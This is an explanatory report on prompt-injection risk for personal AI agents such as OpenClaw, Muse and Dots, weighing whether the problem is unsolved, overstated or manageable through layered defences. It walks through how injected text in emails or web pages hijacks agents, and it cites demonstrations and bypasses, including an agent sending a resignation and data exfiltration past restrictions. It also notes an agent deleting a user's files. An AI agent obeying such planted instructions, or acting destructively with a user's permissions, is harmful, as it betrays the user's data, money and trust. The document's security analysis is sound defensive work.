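# Security of personal AI agents with broad permissions, and how common attacks on them are

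## What personal AI agents can do, and how they can be attacked

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's own accounts, files and devices. An agent can book a flight, pay for it and put the date in the calendar, whereas a chatbot only describes the options. The agent needs permissions to do this. Its permissions are everything it is technically able to read, change, send or spend, including what the current task doesn't require.

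A personal AI agent has to read a lot of text, much of it written by people the user has never met. This creates a security problem because a stranger's text, in an email or on a web page, can steer the agent, which then acts with the user's permissions. People who study the problem disagree about how serious it is. Some hold that the risk remains unsolved for agents with broad permissions. Others think the danger is smaller in practice than published analyses suggest, and still others accept that the risk is real but argue that layered defences make it acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how much they harm their victims.

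### Three agents in use

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, the first of these agents, in November 2025. According to the newsletter article *Agents Unleashed*, it became popular in late January 2026, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. Press reports from those weeks often call it Clawdbot or Moltbot, two of its earlier names. It is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. According to TechSpot, the November 2026 version can browse the web, fill in forms, read and write files, and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. The owner can give it full access to the machine or confine it to a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. OpenClaw also works unattended. The newsletter catalaize, in *OpenClaw*, describes a recurring check in which the agent goes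 down a list, uses whatever tools an item requires, and messages the owner only if there is something to report.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It modelled the agent on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*, but using Muse takes no technical skill. Each user's agent runs on a private virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and people write to it in an app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that sends email, books travel, fills in forms, pays at checkout, negotiates for its owner and keeps working after the owner closes the app. Users can connect it to their mail, calendars, payment services, health apps and smart-home devices, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. They set access separately for each service and can, for example, let Muse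 read mail but not send it. Nine days after the launch, Meta added a Mac version that can also access local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar with the user's permission, according to Columbus (2026), *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

OpenAI's Dots, introduced on 29 September 2026, do much the same from inside ChatGPT. They browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. At first they came with a plan that costs $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A Dot catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.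 A Japanese news item, oaoage's *dots* (2026), reports that a Dot can also log in to websites with the user's saved passwords, again after approval. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses. Depending on how OpenAI filters incoming mail, that could let strangers write to the agent directly.

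Public data on how many people use these products is patchy, and the best is for Muse. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing internal data from some weeks after the launch, reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

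These figures count different things, and the choice between them affects prevalence, which is the number of attacks (or successful attacks) divided by a stated total such as pages, users or agent sessions. For example, the same number of hijacked agents gives a rate four times higher when divided by 2.5 million daily users than when divided by the 10 million people who have ever set up the product.

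The figures for OpenClaw are even less certain. *Agents Unleashed* mentions millions of installations within a few days, and Techpoint Africa's *Everything you should know on OpenClaw AI* counts more than 197,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by mid-February 2026. Neither figure measures regular use, because a star is a bookmark and many people stop using a program soon after installing it. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* still described agents like OpenClaw as popular with programmers but not yet widely used. OpenAI seems to have published no user count for Dots.

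### How an agent works, and where strangers' text gets in

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so ordinary software around it does that and gives the model a set of tools. OpenAI's July 2025 product announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, lists a fairly typical set: a visual browser, a simpler text-only browser, a terminal for typed commands, and direct connections to other programs and to the user's apps.

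An agent works in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request, the maker's standing instructions and a description of the tools. The model picks an action by writing the name of a tool and what the tool should do, and the software runs it. The software then sends the result, such as a web page, a list of emails or an error message, to the model along with everything that came before, and the model picks the next action. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or a question for the user. Even booking a table can take a dozen turns, and the user normally sees only the final output.

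Untrusted content, meaning any text or image that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote, reaches an agent through its tools' results. Common sources are email, web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations. Several selling points of the new products add other sources. An agent that shops reads sellers' pages, and one that negotiates reads the other side's replies. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between customers' agents and companies' agents. Under such a standard, much of what Muse reads would come from another firm's software. Memory prolongs the exposure, since an agent that keeps notes can carry a sentence from Monday's email into Friday's task.

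Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection, and it has two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the AI system, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets somebody else's agent by placing instructions in untrusted content, so that the agent obeys them when it reads the content. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and content as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the victim's device. Indirect injection is the main concern for an agent that takes instructions from one person, but the two forms can overlap in a group chat, where several people can address the same agent.

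In a hypothetical attack, Ines has connected an agent to her email and documents, and every morning she asks it to summarise her new messages. One morning, a stranger sends her an email that reads mostly like a newsletter but includes a passage asking the agent to forward a file, the seating plan for a family wedding, to an outside address. The agent's software fetches the new messages and passes them to the model, including this passage. The model may only mention the odd request in its summary. Or it may act on the request by searching for the file and, once the software has found it, sending it under Ines's name. The attacker doesn't need to break into her account, and to her mail provider this looks like an ordinary message from a program she authorised.

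Small changes in the set-up can change the outcome. If Ines had let the agent read mail but not send it, the agent could not have sent the file. If the product asks for her approval before it sends anything, as Muse does, she can refuse, though she might approve out of habit. And if the bride had written to ask for the seating plan, forwarding it might have been what Ines wanted. A blanket rule that agents must ignore every request in an email would stop the attack but also prevent a fair amount of useful work.

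### Attacks on agents, and two things that are not

This report is about attacks in which an outsider makes a user's agent act against that user. Press coverage of "AI agent risks" tends to group these attacks with two other kinds of event.

Criminals can also use agents to attack other people, who may not own an agent themselves. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* warns of both kinds of risk, saying that the software can expose its owner's sensitive information and that readers should expect "Nigerian prince" scams to become more interactive and convincing. Sometimes an agent does damage without any attacker. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, after she had given it access to her email. This was a reliability failure, so it isn't evidence of how often strangers hijack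 agents. A count of "agent incidents" that includes such cases can rise steeply even if the number of hijackings doesn't change.

Agents can be attacked through ordinary software flaws as well as prompt injection. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malware already running on the computer take control of the agent. Columbus reports that Meta fixed it within a day. A Meta manager stressed that the flaw gave attackers no way in from outside, and Wardle replied that they can trick users into letting them in. Such a flaw is unusually valuable to attackers because it gives them control of an agent. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American, thinks this value is inherent in the product, because the usefulness of agents "requires punching holes through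 every boundary we spent decades building".

Attackers can also use add-ons. OpenClaw users can extend their agent with "skills" written by other people, and early in 2026 a cybersecurity expert published a fake one. According to Tech Brew's *The AI agent craze is molting into a security nightmare*, thousands of people downloaded it, giving it access to their files, programs and login credentials. Indirect prompt injection gets more attention than malware or malicious add-ons, I think because it requires only an agent that reads its owner's mail.

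### From demonstration to loss

A headline about a hijacked agent can refer to any of four things. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on a product or a copy of it, with no real victim, such as Wardle's work on Muse. An attempt is an injected instruction placed where real agents may read it, such as the stranger's email to Ines, whether or not any agent obeys it. A compromise occurs when a real user's agent does what an attacker wanted, as Ines's did when it sent out the seating plan. A loss is the money, data or access that a victim loses through a compromise. Ines lost very little, but the same sequence of actions would have been serious if her agent had sent a tax return instead.

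Evidence that an attack has reached one of these stages is weak evidence that it has reached the next. Researchers can demonstrate an attack that no criminal tries, thousands of attempts can fail, and a compromise may give the attacker nothing of value. Some cases also fall between stages. Real people installed the fake skill, but its author was a security expert and Tech Brew reports no theft. The case is closest to a demonstration, though the people who installed the skill had not agreed to take part.

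A simple formula connects the rungs:

expected loss = sessions × chance of meeting an attack × chance that it succeeds × chance that success causes harm × size of the harm

A session is one stretch of work by an agent, such as Ines's morning summary. Each chance assumes that the previous event has happened. The chance of success is the chance that an attack works once an agent has met it, and the chance of harm is the chance that a compromise causes the victim a loss. Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of sessions in which the agent meets an attack. Multiplying that by the third gives the number of compromises, and multiplying by the last two gives the losses. Demonstrations mainly provide evidence about the third factor, the chance of success. Researchers run an attack many times and report the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent did what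 the attacker wanted.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. If each daily user of Muse ran one session, there would be roughly 2.5 million sessions a day. Suppose one session in 100,000 encounters an attack, one attack in 50 succeeds, half of the successful attacks cause harm, and the average harm is $200. Then 25 sessions a day encounter an attack, one agent is compromised every two days on average, and the expected loss across all users is $50 a day. If one session in 100 encounters an attack and the other assumptions stay the same, there are 500 compromises and $50,000 in expected losses a day. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so even a careful measurement of it cannot show which is closer to reality.

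The formula has two limitations. First, its factors are correlated, because more criminals will plant instructions if attacks begin to succeed more often or agents gain access to larger sums. Second, an average doesn't show how losses are distributed. A daily loss of $50,000 could mean that 250 people lose $200 each or that one person loses their savings, and most people would not consider those equally bad.

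The three camps focus on different factors. Those who call the problem unsolved stress the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm that broad permissions then make possible. They doubt that any existing defence can keep the success rate near zero against an attacker who adapts to it. Those who think the practical risk is lower dispute how likely an agent is to encounter an attack, and they doubt that success rates from tests carry over to ordinary use. Those who favour layered defences aim to lower the chance of success and to limit the harm from attacks that do succeed. Hardly anyone disputes the number of sessions, which is growing fast. The camps contradict one another less than they may appear to, because attacks could be rare today and still often succeed.

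## The case that broad permissions leave the problem unsolved

Those who call the problem unsolved don't have to show that criminals hijack agents every day. Their argument rests on how the systems work, and it has four steps:

1. A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text.
2. No known training makes a model separate the two without fail.
3. An agent with broad permissions turns a single failure into an action in the user's name.
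4. Safety therefore depends on limiting what the agent can reach.

People disagree about whether training could make models resist attacks well enough, and whether limiting an agent's permissions is the only remedy if it doesn't. Hardly anyone disputes how models take in text or what broad permissions allow.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Web developers once faced a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a form field, such as a surname field, and the database runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command beforehand and leaves a slot for the surname. The database then treats whatever arrives in the slot as a name, even if it looks like a command.

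Language models have no such slot, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. Its author, David C, is a technical director there. A database handles a command differently from a surname, but a model handles all text the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything that came before. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The model receives the request to score the CV together with the CV itself, so a candidate may get an interview by hiding an instruction in the CV.

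Developers have tried training models to rank instructions above data, marking which parts of the text are data, and detecting injected instructions before the model acts on them. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. They can make an attack harder, but they offer far less certainty than a parameterised query.

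The evidence that training won't fully protect agents from hostile inputs is mostly historical. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop about agent security, describes two waves of research in which people trained models to resist such inputs and attackers always found workarounds. The paper calls a provable defence built on a language model challenging and "perhaps impossible". "Perhaps" is appropriate because past failures don't prove that such a defence is impossible. People also read both their employer's instructions and strangers' letters, and most learn to treat them differently. A model that receives instructions and untrusted content in a single stream of text could likewise fail very rarely, but there would be no guarantee that it would never fail.

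Users also want an agent to act on some of what it reads, such as a bride's request for her seating plan. To use a tool, an agent has to follow the tool's manual. If it is summarising a bug report that depends on another one, it should probably read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes new code, a practice that security engineers still find hard to make safe. Even a model that recognised every instruction would have to work out which ones its user would want it to follow.

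### The confused deputy

Security specialists have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. It has more authority than the person making a request of it, and that person tricks it into misusing that authority. Suppose a company's print server can write to any file, including the payroll records. An employee with no access to payroll asks it to save a print log under the name of the payroll file. The server overwrites the records without anyone breaking in, because it has permission to write to that file.

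Ines's agent was a confused deputy when it forwarded the seating plan, because it had access to her documents and the stranger did not.

Programmers can repair the print server by making it check whether the employee, and not just the server, has the right to change the file. The same repair fails for an agent because it would have to identify whose request it is carrying out, which a model cannot do reliably. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. If he is right, designers should assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An injected agent that only summarises public web pages produces a misleading summary, but one with access to mail, payments and saved passwords can empty the user's account.

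The article also cites a rule from an exchange on X between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Ines's agent would lose the power to search her documents and send mail as soon as it opened the stranger's message. It also couldn't answer her florist, because the florist has no right to send mail as Ines either.

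### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", gives users a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls some of the content can get such an agent to fetch the private data and send it out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails even when the attacker has completely fooled the model, so the user does not need to trust the model's judgement.

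Willison lists 14 products that were vulnerable to such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. The list records demonstrations and does not count victims. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave, so the fixes did not depend on the model learning to ignore instructions from strangers. But a vendor cannot do this for people who combine tools from several makers, as OpenClaw's users routinely do.

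Each element is there because it is useful. Suppose Ines is helping to organise the wedding and wants her agent to find a caterer.

| Element removed | What the agent can still do | What Ines loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Search for caterers and write to them from an address of its own | It doesn't know the date, the budget or the guests' allergies, and anything she tells it is private data again |
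| Untrusted content | Write to a caterer she has chosen, using her own notes and guest list | It can't look up caterers or read their replies |
| A way to send data out | Read the quotes in her inbox, compare them and draft an answer | It can't contact or pay anyone or look things up online, so she does that herself |

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog, Willison says that an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest element to restrict without making the system far less useful. That is plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about documents. It is less convincing for Muse or Dots, whose main attraction is that they send messages, make bookings and pay for things, because removing those abilities would leave Ines with only a well-informed chatbot.

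OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is close to the third row. It limits outgoing network requests but does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said it removes some functionality and suits people at elevated risk. Willison welcomed it, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

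Blocking every route by which data can leave is also harder than the table suggests, because loading an image or opening a link can send data out. OpenAI explains that restricting an agent to well-known websites helps only partly, since many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Anthropic had limited which web addresses Claude could open, but in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul still got it to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap. In November, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and accessed a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

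The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or buy things can harm its user without leaking any data. Someone who fully follows Willison's advice still needs a separate way to secure those permissions.

### Why ordinary permissions fit agents badly

Phones and computers already limit what programs can reach. Christodorescu and colleagues, who include researchers from Google and two American universities, give four reasons why it is difficult to limit agents in the same way.

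Every secure system has a part that the rest relies on, which engineers call the trusted computing base. In an ordinary computer, it consists of hardware and core software that behave predictably. For example, once a region of memory is marked as data, the processor never runs its contents as a program. In an agent, the language model becomes part of the trusted base, and it behaves predictably only most of the time. If a model enforcing a rule refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can search systematically for the remaining 1%, trying variations until they find an input that looks harmless and breaks the rule.

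Permissions also assume that someone knows in advance what a program is for. An Android app generally has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent's purpose changes with each request. The paper's example is an agent with access to GitLab, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. The user asks it to comment that somebody is working on issue 7745, which requires only opening that page and writing in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The software could wipe the agent's working memory and derive new permissions from the new request alone, which is secure but discards useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to set permissions while that memory contains text from strangers.

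Designers must also decide where to enforce the limits. An agent that operates a browser produces clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about clicks is nearly useless because the same click can open a photo or pay an invoice. Some researchers instead enforce rules on the messages the browser sends to websites, where an action's meaning is clearer. Others have the agent first write its plan as a short program, which ordinary software can inspect. Both approaches are promising, but the first needs information from website operators, and the second assumes that the agent's tools have clear meanings.

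The fourth reason is that an agent acting on what it reads resembles a program that loads code dynamically. A permission system can block the agent from sending mail, but it can't easily distinguish a message prompted by Ines from one prompted by something the agent read.

In practice, a product either grants wide permissions in advance or keeps asking the user for approval, and constant requests may not help much. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its programming agent. Each session included a planted request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the figure to promote an automated alternative, and approving commands in a programming session is not much like approving an email to one's boss. Still, the result suggests that users can't be relied on to catch the attacks that the model misses.

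Limits can still help. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real attacks on agent systems and, for each one, name existing security mechanisms that would have stopped it. Their paper supports the fourth step of the argument quite well, but it also shows that limiting what an agent can reach is hard to implement when nobody knows beforehand what the agent will need.

### The comparison with Windows 95

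Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 newsletter article, compares today's agents with Windows 95, which became notorious for viruses. Windows 95 had to run programs written for its predecessors, so in effect any program could do anything to any data on the machine. Developers relied on this access, so removing it would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time while virus writers invented others. The Chernobyl virus, which hid in unused space in program files so that their size didn't change, infected an estimated sixty million computers. Microsoft eventually moved its customers to a different system, Windows NT, a transition that continued into the 2000s.

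The comparison with Windows 95 works because in both cases the openness that makes the product useful also makes it insecure. But its author acknowledges that it understates how hard agents are to secure. In 1995, computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's problem was getting everyone onto one. Nobody knows how to make a general-purpose AI agent secure by design, even in principle. Published designs either restrict what the agent can do or only make attacks more laborious.

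The comparison with Windows 95 is too gloomy in other respects. Microsoft could not watch what happened on millions of home computers or repair them overnight. OpenAI can monitor its whole user base for new patterns of attack, and Willison counts this as a real advantage because a new attack that works should have only a short time to spread. This helps agents that run in a company's cloud, but it does much less for people who run OpenClaw on their own machines, whose position is closer to that of a Windows 95 owner.

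Second Thoughts also points out that personal computers reached the market in the late 1970s, but viruses did not become a serious problem for another 10 to 15 years. Its author knew of no real attacks on agents in 2025 beyond researchers' tests and some clumsy attempts to influence the review of scientific papers, but expected serious attacks to come sooner than they did with personal computers. According to David C, SQL injection followed a similar course. People first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of data leaks. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they do show that a few years without serious attacks after launch are weak evidence of safety.

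### Who concedes the point

Companies that sell agents have an interest in calling the problem solved, so their admissions carry some weight. The clearest is in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), about the agent in its Atlas web browser. It says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

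OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, such as asking it to go through their email and do whatever is needed. This advice is close to the conclusion of the four-step argument. Nine months later, OpenAI launched Dots, which work continuously across a user's connected apps. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*) that people are handing authority to a system that lacks strong isolation or a clear permission model.

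OpenAI has since changed its emphasis without withdrawing the admission. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer caps the refunds because some customers will lie, and OpenAI likewise wants to limit the effect of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". It also reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person. OpenAI's user guide, *Understanding prompt injections*, still describes an evolving challenge, and its *Safety in building agents* tells developers that agents can be tricked even with the recommended protections in place. For Dots, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a protected workspace,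 rules that the user sets and a separate check before a Dot acts, which suggests that OpenAI does not expect the model to be infallible.

Meta takes the same position on Muse. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that any such agent will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, and that Meta designed the system to assume an attack may be under way. Meta also pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

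David C of the NCSC sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The agency published this advice in December 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection at the top of its list for applications built on language models. Its researcher Ariel Fogel was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

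Anthropic has come closest to denying this. In August 2026 it reported that none of 720 attempted attacks had succeeded against its latest models in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automated safety check switched on. Thariq Shihipar, who works there, said they should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe it but wants more independent confirmation, and he described a kind of attack, using a malicious software package, that he doubts any such check could stop. The result is striking, but it cannot establish the "without fail" of the second step, because a later attempt could still succeed.

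### Unsolved does not mean often exploited

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it does not show how many agents attackers actually compromise. Lock-picking and email scams are both unsolved problems, yet few burglars pick locks, while email scams are everywhere. How common an attack is depends on what it costs, what it earns and how easily a criminal can repeat it, and none of these follows from the way a language model reads text. The argument therefore gives no figure for the chance of meeting an attack, which is one of the terms in the loss formula.

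People who think the problem is unsolved reply that a small failure rate is little comfort when someone is looking for the failures. Ordinary faults happen at random, but an attacker can choose the timing and wording of an attack and try again if it fails. Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade", and he has since said the same of 99%.

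Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If a million agents each read one injected email and the defence stops 99.9% of them, a thousand agents still follow the injected instructions.

The reply assumes that attempts take little effort and that nobody reacts to the ones that fail, but neither is certain. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, as David C points out, and a defender who logs an agent's failed actions may notice the early tries. A provider that sees the same odd email arrive in thousands of inboxes can block it before most agents read it. Attempts also aren't independent. An email that one copy of a model ignores will probably fail against the other copies too, while one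 that works may work on nearly all of them. The attacker is therefore likely to do either much worse or much better than the calculation suggests.

The standard is also debatable. Web developers can call 99% a failing grade because parameterised queries give them a near-perfect alternative. Banks and mail providers have no such alternative for fraud and spam, and they accept filters that let some through. Which comparison fits depends largely on who the user is. A 1% failure rate is dangerous for a journalist whose mailbox a particular adversary wants to read, because that adversary will keep trying. Most people have no such adversary, and their risk depends on how many criminals find it worthwhile to send injected instructions in bulk.

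## The case that the practical risk is lower than analyses suggest

Prompt injection may harm few people even though it is unsolved. For a user to lose anything, a criminal has to choose this attack over others, the injected instruction has to reach an agent with the right tools and settings, the model has to follow it, and the result has to be worth something to the criminal. A worst-case analysis assumes most of these conditions are met.

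Hardly anyone defends this view in full for personal agents, but several people who work on AI security defend parts of it. Thacker (2025) argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what a product lets the model do after an injection. The pseudonymous security blogger chasepd argues in *Prompt injection is overrated* that the field exaggerates how severe most injections are. Schulhoff tells companies in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that in 99% of cases they needn't worry whether their AI systems can resist such attacks. He knows how easily the models fail, because he ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. Both percentages are rough personal estimates.

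The most confident claims come from Anthropic's staff and concern its programming agent, Claude Code. Willison reports that Cat Wu, who works on it, said in the summer of 2026 that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack that he says works 80% of the time, even with Anthropic's automated safety check switched on. It used harmful files rather than injected instructions, so it doesn't strictly contradict the claim about injection, but the computer's owner would be no better off than after an injection attack.

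### No catastrophe so far

By early 2026 many people were using agents, and nobody had publicly reported a catastrophe caused by prompt injection. Willison is a credible source on this because he has warned about the danger for years. In September 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". In May 2026 he wrote of an agent security disaster "that we still haven't seen", and in August it was still a prediction.

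The statement still seems to hold for personal agents in early December 2026. The nearest thing to a counterexample is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. The thieves hijacked an AI tool, but it belonged to Binance and was only one part of a long operation.

Smaller attacks have succeeded. Early in 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline, another programming agent. Its makers had been warned that an injected instruction could expose their publishing credentials, but they were slow to act. Willison notes that the attacker could have put almost anything into the tampered version but only made it install OpenClaw. No serious harm followed, but that was the attacker's choice, so it is weak evidence of how well Cline's users were protected.

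The lack of a reported catastrophe is stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. Victims and banks tend to notice missing money, so if criminals were emptying thousands of accounts through agents, somebody would probably have reported it. Stolen information is easier to miss. If an agent forwards Ines's tax return to an attacker, she still has her copy and nothing looks broken. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) makes a similar point about companies. Their monitoring looks for errors and crashes, but a model that follows a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer. This explains how attacks could stay hidden, but it isn't evidence that many do.

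Prompt injection also ranks lower in recorded incidents than in expert opinion. For its 2026 ranking, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' judgement with real incidents for the first time. According to RockCyber, prompt injection came first among roughly 29 experts but twelfth in 6,639 classified incidents. Agreement between the two rankings, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.20, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means a perfect match. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement may be moderate or no better than chance.

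Part of the gap probably exists because databases of software flaws list a particular fault in a particular version of a product, while a prompt injection often has no faulty version to name and no patch to issue. The incidents are also little reason to worry less about broad permissions. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity as saying that expert opinion and the record match most clearly on this risk. However, the category includes accidents as well as attacks.

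Another, simpler explanation for the lack of serious damage is that agents are new. Schulhoff says nothing really damaging has happened partly because companies haven't deployed agents widely and partly because agents aren't very good yet. The release dates support his first point. By early December 2026, Muse had been on sale for just under three months and Dots for about two, so most of the evidence so far concerns OpenClaw and programmers' tools. Any claim about whether attacks will follow the new users is a forecast.

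### Warnings that quiet months cannot refute

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP argues instead that the count of successful injections in a public database is low because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may well be true, and records of blocked attempts could help to test it. But a high count would also have justified ranking the risk first, so the count can't be much of a test of that ranking.

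In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that a failure can show a system is insecure, but no observation can show it is secure, because a failure may still come later. A prediction that an attack will happen therefore can't be refuted unless it comes with a deadline.

Observation also can't refute a claim that a precaution is necessary, because no observation can show that a system is secure without it. People therefore have reason to add precautions when new attacks appear, but they never get evidence that justifies dropping one. Herley says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but no number of years without incident would refute the advice to choose a longer one.

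He also distinguishes attacks that can happen from attacks that will. Demonstrations on agents show only that an attack can happen. Security textbooks often treat the two as the same, on the grounds that computer attacks cost so little that criminals will try everything.

Herley's reasoning also counts against the optimists, because no number of months without an incident can show that agents are secure. Rehberger argues that AI companies are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security. He calls this "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's phrase for how an organisation that skips a precaution and gets away with it comes to regard skipping it as normal. Her idea helps explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger's warning doesn't include an estimate of how often attackers succeed.

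Herley's paper does favour predictions that come with a date. Willison predicted a Challenger-like disaster involving programming agents for 2026, and says he very much hopes to be wrong. His forecast can be proved false, unlike a warning that disaster will come eventually.

### Attackers have cheaper options

Criminals can choose attacks other than indirect prompt injection. Researchers at Google searched an archive of the public web for injected instructions and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts at promotion, with little sign that attackers had used published research on a large scale. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh effort against benefit. Indirect injection used to be exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

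Phishing is more predictable for a criminal than injecting instructions into an agent. With a password stolen through a fake login page, the criminal can log in, look around and decide what to take. An attacker who injects an instruction has to decide in advance what to ask for, and the agent may do only part of it, ignore it, or alert the user by mentioning the odd request in a morning summary.

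Attackers also have easy methods that involve no trickery. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the security company Rapid7, 62% of the software flaws that attackers exploited required no stolen password and no click from a victim, up from 53% a year earlier. This suggests that criminals have plenty of opportunities without learning to hijack agents. But Rapid7's figures concern flaws in exposed systems, and they don't compare the effort of tricking Ines with the effort of tricking her agent, which is the comparison the argument needs.

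The economics of bulk crime support arguments for both lower and higher risk. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) cites a spam campaign that sent 350 million messages and produced $2,731 in sales, or about $8 per million messages. A return that low makes sense only if sending a message costs almost nothing, and an email containing an injected instruction costs no more to send than any other. The attacker's main expense is finding an instruction that works, and that expense can be spread over every recipient.

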